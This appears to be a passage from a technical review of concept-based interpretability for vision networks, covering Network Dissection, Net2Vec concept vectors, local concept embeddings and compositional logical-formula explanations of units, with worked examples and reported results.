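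A looser activation threshold would remove the upper limit, but it would also change the names. When Zhou and colleagues let units fire on up to 4% of locations, more units received general names such as colours and textures. In their example, the best name for both a unit that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses became "brown". A threshold tighter than 0.5% made the method miss some objects. The masks were the same in every case, so whether a unit is called "horse" or "brown" depends partly on a number the researchers chose.

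### Human ratings of the names

Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to evaluate the names given to units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They compared these names with descriptions that people had written for the same units in the 2014 study of scene networks. According to Zhou and colleagues, three people had described each unit, and the researchers used the most common description or, if there was no agreement, the one whose writer was most confident. Workers then judged whether that description was valid, and if it was, the unit counted as interpretable.

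In the main test, workers saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a given word or phrase described most of those regions. The human descriptions and Network Dissection's names appeared in random order, and the workers did not know which was which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Of these, objects, parts or materials | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection's names accepted |
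|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 24 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 124 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 153 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 138 | 91% | 71% |

In conv5, the method gave an acceptable name to about 138 of the 194 interpretable units. The test left out the layer's other 62 units, for which people had no valid description, so the method acceptably named about 54% of all 256. The comparison also favours the human descriptions, which had all passed a first round of voting. The 91% therefore measures how consistently people accept a description and is only weak evidence of how often they can describe a unit.

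Among the conv5 units, workers accepted 75% of the method's names for objects. For scenes, they accepted 86% of its names, slightly more than the 81% of human descriptions they accepted. For textures, they accepted only 39% of its names, compared with 96% of the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures fit only a minority of the units there.

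Some disagreements are as much about wording as substance. For one unit in conv4, people wrote "horizontal lines" where the method chose "crosswalk", and for another they wrote "windows" where it chose "chequered". A pattern of window panes could be called either, and 15 highlighted patches may not be enough to decide. The workers also saw only each unit's strongest responses, a weakness this test shares with the earlier crowd-naming study.

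### Rotating the units

Naming units one at a time makes sense only if single units are more meaningful than random combinations of units. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the two are equally meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 with 256 combinations of them.

They made the mixtures with a random rotation. In a layer with only two units, one for lamps with value $a$ and one for grass with value $b$, a rotation of 45 degrees gives two new values:

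$$r_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The first is high for lamps and for grass, so neither name fits it well. But no information is lost, because rotating back recovers $a$ and $b$ exactly. The same is true with 256 units. If $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the original layer, $Q$ is the rotation and $g$ is the rest of the network, then a network that receives $Qf(\mathbf{x})$ and first applies the reverse rotation $Q^T$ makes exactly the same predictions as before:

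$$g(Q^T Q f(\mathbf{x})) = g(f(\mathbf{x})).$$

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. The counts should have been about equal if random mixtures of units were as meaningful as the units themselves. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell steadily as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation 10 times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors dropped in both, and more steeply in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

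They also checked that a network could learn to use the rotated layer without being given the reverse rotation. They froze the early layers of a scene classifier and retrained the later ones from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation, 51.9% without it, and 50.3% for the original network.

In the experiment, individual units matched human concepts far more often than chance would predict, so it is reasonable to try to name them. The results also indicate that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how easy its units are to name, since two networks can make identical predictions and differ fivefold in their number of unique detectors. Single units did better than random mixtures of units, but the experiment does not show that they are the best place to look. A mixture chosen to match a concept might do better still, which is the idea behind Net2Vec.

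Later work narrowed the first conclusion. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) argue that single units are special because of ReLU, a function that acts on each unit separately and turns negative values into zero. Swapping units or multiplying them by positive numbers gives the same result before or after ReLU, but mixing them does not. Without ReLU, nothing in the layer's design would distinguish a single unit from a mixture of units.

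They tested this on ResNet-50, in which each block adds its input to its output and then applies ReLU to the sum. In the standard network, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as in AlexNet. In a version trained without this last ReLU, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks it, rotation increased the number. Before rotation, both networks without this ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the standard ResNet-50. The case for naming single units is therefore strong for layers like AlexNet's conv5 and weak for layers without such a ReLU.

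### Comparing networks in 2017

Zhou and colleagues used the same masks to compare the main network designs of the time. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They acknowledge that the measure may favour large networks. VGG had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units.

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. "Network Dissection" attributes this to scenes containing many objects, so that detecting objects helps a network recognise the scene. Broden's contents may also have contributed, since much of the dataset consists of scene photographs from ADE20K. ImageNet also has many classes for dog breeds, and units that detect different breeds would all count as detectors of one concept if Broden's only label for them were "dog".

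The training task also affected which detectors a network developed. Twelve networks learned without human labels, for example by solving picture puzzles or predicting the sound that accompanies a video frame. They developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since it never received colour as input.

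The researchers could also follow single units over time. Object and part detectors began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps. One unit detected roads before it detected cars. When a network trained on ImageNet was retrained on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their labels, while a unit that had detected white dogs began detecting waterfalls.

### Where the masks enter

The first four steps of the method use no labels, only the network, a set of photographs and the activation threshold. Human annotation enters in step 5, as the mask $L_c$, and in the rule that selects which images count for a concept. Every name and score in the later steps depends on this annotation.

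Without the masks, the method would still produce $M_k$, the regions where each unit fires most strongly, but these would be unnamed image patches. It could not compute IoU, count unique detectors or automatically compare two networks.

Pictures alone can also make a unit look more consistent than it is. In the rotation experiment, Zhou and colleagues found a mixture of units that looked like a good head detector from its top image patches, which all seemed to show heads. But its IoU over the full dataset was lower than that of the best single unit, because IoU also accounts for the heads the mixture missed and the other things it fired on.

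People had to outline regions for only 850 of the 1,376 entries in Broden's table, which are the objects, parts and materials. The 515 scenes and textures needed only one label per image, and a program labelled the 11 colours. Image-level labels could also replace the outlines, but they are not enough to confirm that a unit fired on the object itself. A segmentation model can also draw the outlines, as one did in the 2020 study of VGG-16.

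Hand-drawn outlines matter more in conv5 than in conv1. In the human evaluation, 55 of the 57 interpretable units in conv1 were colour or texture units, so the outlines contributed almost nothing there. In conv5, 138 of the 194 interpretable units were object, part or material units. A study of only the first layer could do without the outlines, which are the most expensive annotation, but workers rejected most of the method's names for that layer.

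## Net2Vec: concepts spread over many units

Network Dissection labels each unit with a single concept, but a layer has far fewer units than Broden has concepts. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) take this as a reason to study units together. They probed AlexNet with 1,189 of Broden's concepts, about 4.6 for each of the 256 units in conv5. If the layer encodes most of these concepts, some of them must share units.

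This argument rules out a separate unit for every concept, but it does not show that any particular concept needs several units, because the layer might not encode much of the vocabulary.

Fong and Vedaldi give more direct evidence of sharing in the *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, which list 13 conv5 units that each scored an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept. Unit 66 scored 0.21 for both "horse" and "sheep" and 0.20 for "cow". Fong and Vedaldi suspect that it responds to the torsos of farm animals, which would be one coherent concept without a common name. Unit 55 scored 0.18 for "washer" and 0.21 for "tunnel", perhaps because both have a dark, round opening. IoU scores alone cannot distinguish a unit that responds to one unnamed concept from one that serves several concepts.

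### Fitting weights to masks

Network Dissection looks for the concept that best matches each unit. Net2Vec instead looks for the combination of units that best matches each concept, as the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) explains. For one concept, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the probing images through the network and discard all but the top 0.5% of each unit's activation values, the same threshold as in Network Dissection.
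2. Multiply each unit's thresholded map by a weight, add up the results, and enlarge the sum to the size of the annotation mask.
3. Apply the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
4. Compare the result with the human mask, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat.

The predicted mask is therefore

$$M(\mathbf{x}; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \tilde{A}_k(\mathbf{x})\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

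where $\tilde{A}_k$ is the thresholded map of unit $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A pixel counts as part of the concept if its value is above 0.5, which means that the weighted sum is positive.

Weights can be negative, which lets the method separate concepts that share a unit. Suppose one unit fires on the torsos of farm animals and another on wool, and each thresholded map is 1 where its unit fires and 0 elsewhere. With weights of 2 and −3, a pixel on a horse gets σ(2) = 0.88 and a pixel on a sheep gets σ(−1) = 0.27. The combination detects horses, although neither unit does alone.

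Most concepts cover only a small part of an image, so the training loss has to compensate for their size. With $L_c$ as the human mask, Net2Vec minimises the average over all pixels of

$$-\big[\alpha\, M L_c + (1-\alpha)(1-M)(1-L_c)\big],$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the average share of an image that the concept covers. If lamps cover 1% of the pixels, each lamp pixel counts 99 times as much as any other pixel. Without this correction, a combination that marked nothing would be right about 99% of the pixels.

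The formula resembles binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, but leaves out the logarithms. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) point out in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* that this makes the problem non-convex, so training can settle on suboptimal weights. Linear methods of this kind can also be unstable. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) reports that several training runs for the same concept produce different weights, and it reduces this problem by combining runs.

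### The version without masks

Fong and Vedaldi also trained weights to predict whether an image contains the concept at all. This version averages each unit's map into one number, $\bar{A}_k$, and computes

$$f(\mathbf{x}; w, b) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k \bar{A}_k(\mathbf{x})\Big),$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. It needs only image-level labels, and training draws equally on images with and without the concept.

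All 1,189 concepts could be used for classification, but only 682 had masks for segmentation. Subtracting Broden's 515 scenes and textures from its total of 1,197 concepts also leaves 682. People had outlined all 682 except the 11 colours.

### Combinations compared with single units

In conv5, the learned combination matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts in segmentation and 88.1% in classification. The largest improvements were about 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in classification accuracy.

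A combination of units has an advantage over a single unit on the images used to fit it, because it can reproduce any single unit's output by setting the other weights to zero. It can still do worse on new images if the weights fit patterns specific to the training images, or if training fails to find good weights.

Most concepts did not need all 256 units. Segmentation performance levelled off at about 16 units for objects and at fewer for materials and parts, while classification performance levelled off at 40 to 50 units on average. Results varied by object. "Airplane" and "sofa" kept improving as Fong and Vedaldi added units, "bird" and "cow" peaked early and then declined slightly, and "bottle" and "chair" did best with one unit, though their scores were low throughout.

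Networks trained without human labels gained more from combining units than networks trained with labels. Network Dissection found few object detectors in networks trained without labels, but it counted only single units. A network can also hold information about objects across several units, which that count misses.

Combinations also work on more of the images that show a concept. For many of these images, the best single unit had an IoU of zero, so it did not fire on the concept at all. Even a unit's strongest responses can be wrong. Unit 96 was the best single unit for "train", but the first photograph of a train ranked 27th among the images that activated it most. Most of the top images for the learned combination suited "train", although they included buses and a washing machine.

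### Why fitted weights need more labels

Network Dissection uses labels only to score existing units. Net2Vec also uses them to learn the weights, and it needs more labelled images to check whether those weights work on new photographs.

In classification, Fong and Vedaldi found that most of the concepts for which the combination did worse than the best single unit had fewer than 100 training examples. With so few examples, 256 weights and a constant can easily fit details unrelated to the concept. Choosing one unit out of 256 is less prone to this error. A rare concept may therefore have enough labels for Network Dissection but too few for Net2Vec.

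In segmentation, a single image supplies many labelled pixels, but the network's maps are too coarse for small concepts. Most of the concepts on which combining units did worse than using a single unit covered about 1% of an image on average. AlexNet's conv5 maps have 13 × 13 cells, so such a concept fills fewer than two of the 169. More photographs would provide more of these small regions but would not make the maps finer.

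*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) cites the cost of masks as an obstacle to applying supervised concept analysis, including Net2Vec, to object detectors. The classification version of Net2Vec doesn't need masks, but its weights capture something slightly different from those of the segmentation version.

### Concept vectors and their arithmetic

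The weights for a concept, one per unit, form a concept vector, also called a concept embedding. In conv5, each vector has 256 numbers. Concepts that rely on the same units in the same proportions have similar vectors, so researchers can compare concepts by the angle between their vectors.

Net2Vec also adds and subtracts concept vectors, as others had done with word vectors. The vector for "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" is close to the vector for "sky". Mikriukov and colleagues cite another of Net2Vec's examples, that "tree" is roughly "wood" plus "green". These results suggest that the layer represents some concepts as sums of simpler ones, but part of the pattern may come from the labels. Many pixels labelled "sky" are also labelled "blue", so the two vectors would have something in common in any layer that represents colour.

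The type of label affects which concepts have similar vectors. When Fong and Vedaldi grouped the vectors learned from masks, one group contained dogs, cats, horses, sheep, cows and elephants. The vectors learned from image-level labels depended more on setting. Indoor animals such as cats and dogs were separate from outdoor animals such as horses and cows, and birds were near airplanes. This makes sense because a classifier can use the sky to help recognise a bird, while a segmentation model is penalised for marking the sky as part of the bird.

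Masks reduce but don't eliminate this dependence on context. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They tested more than 50 concepts and seven network designs, and found that Net2Vec's vectors frequently captured background biases and that some performed worse on road scenes. An animal detector with this flaw could miss an animal crossing the road.

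The experiment can also help locate the source of the bias. If training a vector on varied backgrounds removes the bias, the original concept images caused it. Otherwise, the bias may come from the network itself. Both tests need masks that mark which pixels to cut out.

### What can be read and what the network uses

A successful concept vector shows that a simple formula can find the concept in a layer's activations. Schwalbe and colleagues explain why the formula has to be simple. The photograph contains enough information for a person to find the lamp, so a powerful enough classifier could find it even if the network passed on its input unchanged. If the classifier can only compute a weighted sum, the network must have done most of the processing needed to find it.

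Even so, the weights do not show which units encode the concept. Suppose that unit 1 responds to lamps and to brightness, while unit 2 responds only to brightness. If $a$ is the strength of the lamp signal and $b$ is the brightness, then

$$u_1 = a + b, \qquad u_2 = b, \qquad u_1 - u_2 = a.$$

The best weights for finding lamps are 1 for unit 1 and −1 for unit 2. Unit 2 does not respond to lamps, but its weight has the same magnitude as unit 1's because it is used to cancel the brightness.

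*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) therefore distinguishes between two vectors. The decoding direction, here (1, −1), finds a concept in the activations. The encoding direction, here (1, 0), is how the activations change when more of the concept is present. To test whether the network uses the lamp concept, a researcher can shift the activations along the encoding direction and check whether the prediction changes. A shift along (1, −1) would also alter the second unit's brightness signal. Net2Vec learns decoding directions, so its vectors can show where a concept is but not whether later layers use it.

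Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how far decodability and causal influence can diverge in a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into patches and keeps a vector, or token, for each patch, plus an extra token from which it makes its prediction. Huang and Chang trained one to count black squares and rectangles. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to read the total count from a single token. They also copied tokens from one image's run into another's to see whether the network's answer changed.

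In the final layers, the classifier could read the count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token had no effect on the answer. The classifier was much less accurate in the middle layers, yet when Huang and Chang copied an object's token there from an image with two objects into an image with one, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. A linear classifier can therefore both overstate and understate a token's role. The images were artificial and the task was counting, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens with concepts such as lamps or dogs. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites related evidence that removing a property from a network's internal representation often leaves its predictions unchanged.

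Researchers can also test directly on photographs whether a model uses a concept. In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) traced the predictions of two object detectors back to a chosen layer, kept only the part along a concept vector, and traced that part back to the pixels. For "wheel", the highlighted pixels were concentrated on wheels. But the results differed greatly between concept vectors, and Motzkus and colleagues call for more work on obtaining vectors that capture a concept thoroughly. This test also needs masks, because one of its measures is the share of the highlighting that falls inside the annotated region.

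### One vector per image

Net2Vec learns one vector for all cars, but a network may represent nearby and distant cars differently. Mikriukov and colleagues developed local concept embeddings (LoCEs) to find such differences. The method is almost the same as Net2Vec, except that it fits a separate vector to each image to separate the car from its background. Researchers can then group similar vectors and look at the images they came from.

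In two object detectors, the vectors for "car" formed groups for nearby, mid-distance and distant cars. The four image classifiers had only the nearby and mid-distance groups, possibly because their training images usually showed objects close up. The vectors for "car", "truck" and "bus" also overlapped. Some of this overlap came from the labels, because annotators had marked the same region as both a car and a truck, and "truck" covered everything from pickups to semi-trailers. Overlap between vectors can therefore reveal annotation problems as well as confusion in the network.

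Mikriukov and colleagues compared several methods on 3,212 masks from 19 concepts. The table gives the average IoU in a deep layer of each network. "Group vector" is the average of the best-matching group of similar LoCEs.

| Network | Best single unit | Net2Vec, 16 units | Net2Vec, all units | Group vector | Image's own LoCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
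| MobileNetV3 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| EfficientNet | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DETR | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| ViT | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| SWIN | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Combinations of units also outperform single units in networks other than AlexNet. Sixteen units were not enough in these networks, but the comparison with AlexNet is imperfect because Mikriukov and colleagues set all but the 16 most important weights to zero, whereas Fong and Vedaldi learned weights specifically for the units they kept.

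The comparison favors the last two columns over Net2Vec because each LoCE is tested on the image used to fit it, and the group vectors benefit from the choice of the best match. Still, the group vectors' lead in five of the six networks is consistent with one vector per concept losing information. Averaging all the LoCEs for a concept gave worse results than Net2Vec in every network in the table.

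A LoCE can score highly even when the network has not learned the concept. Mikriukov and colleagues also fitted vectors to 165 photographs of capybaras, which were absent from the networks' training data. In five of the six networks, the average IoU was between 0.75 and 0.91 in every layer tested. The networks had learned features that could separate a capybara from its background, such as fur or an animal's outline, but the label "capybara" came from the people who collected and outlined the photographs.

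## Compositional Explanations: describing a unit with a logical formula

Compositional Explanations combines many concepts to match one unit, whereas Net2Vec combines many units to match one concept. Mu and Andreas (2020) developed the method in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* because a single label is often too simple. For example, the label "dog" is only partly right for a unit that fires on dog faces, cat bodies and car windows. The method uses the same masks and IoU score as Network Dissection, but it can describe a unit with a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

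### Combining masks

Logical operators act on masks one pixel at a time, so any formula over labelled concepts has a mask of its own:

- "A OR B" marks the pixels that carry either label.
- "A AND B" marks the pixels that carry both.
- "A AND NOT B" marks the pixels that carry A but not B.

Every concept in the vocabulary $C$ counts as a formula, and joining formulas with an operator gives another formula. If $\mathcal{L}_N$ is the set of all formulas with at most $N$ concept terms, the description of unit $k$ is

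$$\hat{L}_k = \arg\max_{L \in \mathcal{L}_N} \mathrm{IoU}_{k,L}.$$

With $N = 1$, this is Network Dissection. With $N = 3$, there are too many formulas for a program to try them all. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, which allow about 12 billion ways to chain three different concepts with these operators, although many of the results are equivalent or empty.

Compositional Explanations therefore uses beam search, which keeps a short list (the "beam") of the best formulas found so far. Each step extends every formula on the list by one concept, scores the results and keeps only the best. The beam holds 10 formulas, so each step scores roughly 33,000 candidates.

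### One search step on toy masks

The strip below represents 12 pixels. A 1 in the top row means the unit fires at that pixel, and a 1 in any other row means the pixel has that row's label.

```
pixel    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
unit     1  1  1  1  1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
water    1  1  1  .  .  1  1  .  .  .  .  .
river    .  .  .  1  1  .  .  1  .  .  .  .
blue     .  .  .  .  .  1  1  .  1  1  .  .
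tree     .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  1  1
```

Alone, "water" has an IoU of 3/7 (0.43), "river" has 2/6 (0.33), and "blue" and "tree" have 0. A beam of two keeps "water" and "river". The program then extends both, and "water" gives these scores:

| | river | blue | tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| water OR ... | 5/8 = 0.63 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| water AND ... | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| water AND NOT ... | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

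The only better formula that comes from extending "river" is "river OR water", which is the same as "water OR river". The new beam therefore holds "water OR river" and "water AND NOT blue". The program keeps every concept available for later steps because one that is useless as a starting point, as "blue" was, can still be useful as an exclusion.

In the next step, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" marks pixels 1 to 5 and pixel 8, for an IoU of 5/6 (0.83). "(water AND NOT blue) OR river" marks the same pixels. The formulas differ in meaning because only the second includes blue rivers, but the strip has no blue river, so their scores are equal.

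### Results for a scene classifier

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 scenes. They probed the units with the ADE20K images from Broden, which are labelled for scenes, objects, parts and colours, and kept Network Dissection's 0.5% activation threshold.

The mean IoU was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas brought little further improvement.

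Adding terms to a formula can reveal more about what a unit detects, as it did for unit 106. The unit's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Three concepts raised the score to 0.12, and ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula included bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excluded football fields and railings. The unit responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label.

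Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 units and sorted them by eye.

| Type of formula | Units | Example of the type |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts related in both appearance and meaning | 50 | sink OR toilet OR bathtub |
| Concepts that look alike but have no obvious relation in meaning | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
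| Unrelated concepts | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" classifies 88 of 128 units (69%) as having learned a meaningful combination of concepts and the other 40 (31%) as polysemantic. A single label cannot show this distinction, because a unit for sports fields and a unit for bookcases and fire stations each get one noun.

### Vertical rails

Mu and Andreas concluded from the images that the unit described by the seemingly unrelated terms "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, such as the bars of a cradle. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only list labelled objects that often have them.

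This is a poor substitute. The formula's mask covers everything with those labels, including the cradle's mattress and the bus's wheels, and it misses rails on anything not in the formula. The formula also never contains the word "rails". People supplied that name after looking at pictures, much as they did for ACE's clusters.

The same applies to all 28 units of this type. Excluding them leaves 60 of the 128 units (47%) with a formula whose terms make sense together without the images. The 69% figure is therefore better evidence of what the units respond to than of how often the method can describe it.

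### Better fit or more meaning

The best attainable IoU can only rise or stay the same as the limit on formula length increases, because every formula with at most three terms also has at most ten. A higher IoU therefore doesn't by itself show that a longer formula is a better description. Mu and Andreas also choose and score formulas on the same images, so part of the gain may come from chance patterns in the dataset.

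Their appendix lists the formulas for the first 40 units without selection, which makes it possible to see what the extra terms do.

| Unit | One concept | Three concepts | Up to ten concepts | Researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | vineyard (0.057) | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field (0.127) | also excludes hedges (0.133) | fields of plants |
| 16 | indoor ice rink (0.031) | ice rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym (0.064) | adds windmills, hangars, fire escapes and others (0.112) | polysemantic |
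| 24 | fireplace (0.053) | fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit (0.058) | adds microwaves, excludes five other things (0.060) | polysemantic |
| 32 | red (0.045) | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring (0.058) | adds throne rooms, telephone booths, buses and others (0.069) | red things |

For unit 7, the second and third concepts more than double the score and make the description more accurate. For unit 24, adding five exclusions and the concept "microwave" raises the score by only 0.002. The program adds "microwave" twice, and the formula for unit 26 repeats both "aqueduct" and "viaduct".

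For unit 32, the longer formula fits better but is less meaningful. The researchers themselves describe the unit as "red", but the search replaces "red" with a list of places and objects that tend to be red. The activation threshold probably contributes to this, because it limits the IoU more for a common colour than for a list of red objects, which covers a smaller area.

Longer formulas also make Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 easier to pass. Of the first 40 units, 26 pass it with one concept and 38 with three. Mu and Andreas describe at least four of the 12 additional units as polysemantic, so a unit can qualify as a detector because its formula lists several unrelated concepts. A study that compares networks by counting detectors would need a higher cut-off for longer formulas.

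The uniqueness of the formulas is also ambiguous. When each unit was described with one concept, 15 units shared the name "pool table", and only 42% of the names belonged to a single unit, whereas with ten concepts every unit had its own formula. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialisation, but with billions of formulas to choose from, two units with slightly different activation maps would rarely get the same one.

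La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that IoU should not be the only measure, since longer formulas can raise it artificially. For one alternative measure, they hide everything in an image except the regions the label covers, run the image through the network again, and measure how similar the unit's activations are to the original ones. On ResNet-18, formulas with three concepts had a higher average IoU than single concepts (0.08 compared with 0.05) but a slightly lower similarity (0.57 compared with 0.62). The scores varied widely between units, so the lower similarity is not evidence that formulas are worse.

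The best evidence that formulas can add meaning comes from editing images. Mu and Andreas found that a unit for non-blue water contributed strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a photograph blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks trained on Places365. The single label "water" would not have suggested this edit. The formula for another unit, which contributes to "clean room", suggested that adding an igloo could produce that prediction. When they pasted an igloo into a corridor, the prediction did change to "clean room", though other networks did not make that mistake. Mu and Andreas selected these examples, and some results depended on the size and position of the pasted object.

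### IoU and accuracy

Mu and Andreas also asked whether units with higher IoU are more useful to the network. For each unit, they measured the classifier's accuracy on the inputs where the unit fired, then compared this with the IoU of the unit's formula. The correlation was 0.31, so IoU accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. The correlation grew stronger as they allowed longer formulas.

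They repeated the analysis on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using words and parts of speech as the concepts, and found a correlation of −0.60. The units that formulas described best had learned shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. A high IoU therefore means a unit's activity matches the chosen labels, and whether this goes with good performance depends on the labels. For scenes, annotators had labelled the objects and parts that help people recognise a place, so a positive correlation is unsurprising.

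### Optimal formulas

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates early. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find it. For each partial formula, their program calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. It discards a partial formula only when its highest possible score is below a score that another formula is certain to reach, so it never rules out the best formula.

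Calculating the bounds takes little compute because the program counts pixels with one label separately from pixels with several. The effect of each operator on a pixel with only one label is known in advance. Combining its label with another concept using OR or AND NOT keeps the pixel, while using AND removes it. Only pixels with several labels require an estimate.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the optimal formulas with those found by a beam search of width five, allowing three concepts per formula and using all of Broden. In the table below, the column for lower IoU follows from their breakdown of the differences, and the last column covers only units where the two searches disagreed.

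| Network | Beam formula differs from the optimal one | Beam formula has a lower IoU | Mean IoU, beam and optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 7% | 0.073 and 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 23% | 0.046 and 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 28% | 0.039 and 0.041 |

They report that 10–40% of beam-search explanations are suboptimal when concepts overlap. The average loss in IoU is small, and the disagreements are most common in the network where the formulas fit worst. But formulas with similar scores can be worded very differently. For unit 30 of ResNet-18, beam search found "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.088. The optimal formula was "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with 0.100. Mu and Andreas had obtained 0.089 for the same unit with a limit of ten concepts. Beam search adds one concept at a time, so it can reach the optimal formula only if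 it keeps "table AND dining room" as a candidate before adding "balcony interior".

The remaining disagreements are ties like the one in the toy example. In one case, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but Broden has no ball pits in dining rooms to support that reading. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but applies the exclusion only to flowers, where it can be tested on the images.

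The percentages might be lower for the original method, which used a beam of ten. For unit 39, the narrower beam found "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", while Mu and Andreas had already found "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", which La Rosa and Gilpin later proved optimal. This case also shows that the optimal formula isn't necessarily the most meaningful, since the suboptimal one reads more like a description of a single thing.

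Finding a formula that is guaranteed to be optimal takes about as long as the original search. On Broden, the optimal search averaged 96 minutes per ResNet-18 unit, compared with 99 minutes for an unguided beam search. A beam search guided by the new estimates took about two minutes.

### Weaker activations

All these formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activation values. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero values into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar numbers, and searched for a three-concept formula to describe each range. They call the method Clustered Compositional Explanations. The table gives their results for ResNet-18.

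| Activation range | Mean IoU | Ranges with a default formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The default formulas are mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found formulas of this kind for every range in untrained networks, so such a formula indicates that the unit has no particular preference at that level of activity. Yet these formulas have the highest IoU in the table, because the lowest range and common colours both cover large areas, which overlap substantially even by chance. Scores from different ranges are therefore not comparable.

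Many units became more specific in the higher activation ranges. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. Other units responded to different concepts at different levels, such as unit 368, which responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks. When La Rosa and colleagues required the formulas for all ranges to be related, about 85% of the 128 units they inspected were polysemantic, compared with 31% in the earlier study. They caution that such judgements are subjective. The higher figure is also partly due to the stricter requirement, which a unit fails if its weak and strong responses are unrelated.

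### Broader labels from a dictionary

A long list joined by OR is sometimes a roundabout way of naming a category. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, get the category names from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning and records, for example, that a cat is a feline and a feline is an animal. If every cat is an animal, every pixel labelled "cat" is also an animal pixel. The mask for a broader concept is therefore the union of the masks for the narrower ones:

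$$L_{\text{animal}}(\mathbf{x}) = L_{\text{cat}}(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_{\text{dog}}(\mathbf{x}) \cup \dots$$

Linking Broden's 672 object labels to WordNet produced masks for 1,177 concepts without any new outlines. In AlexNet, the added concepts made up more than half of the concepts that matched a unit by IoU, even at low cut-offs.

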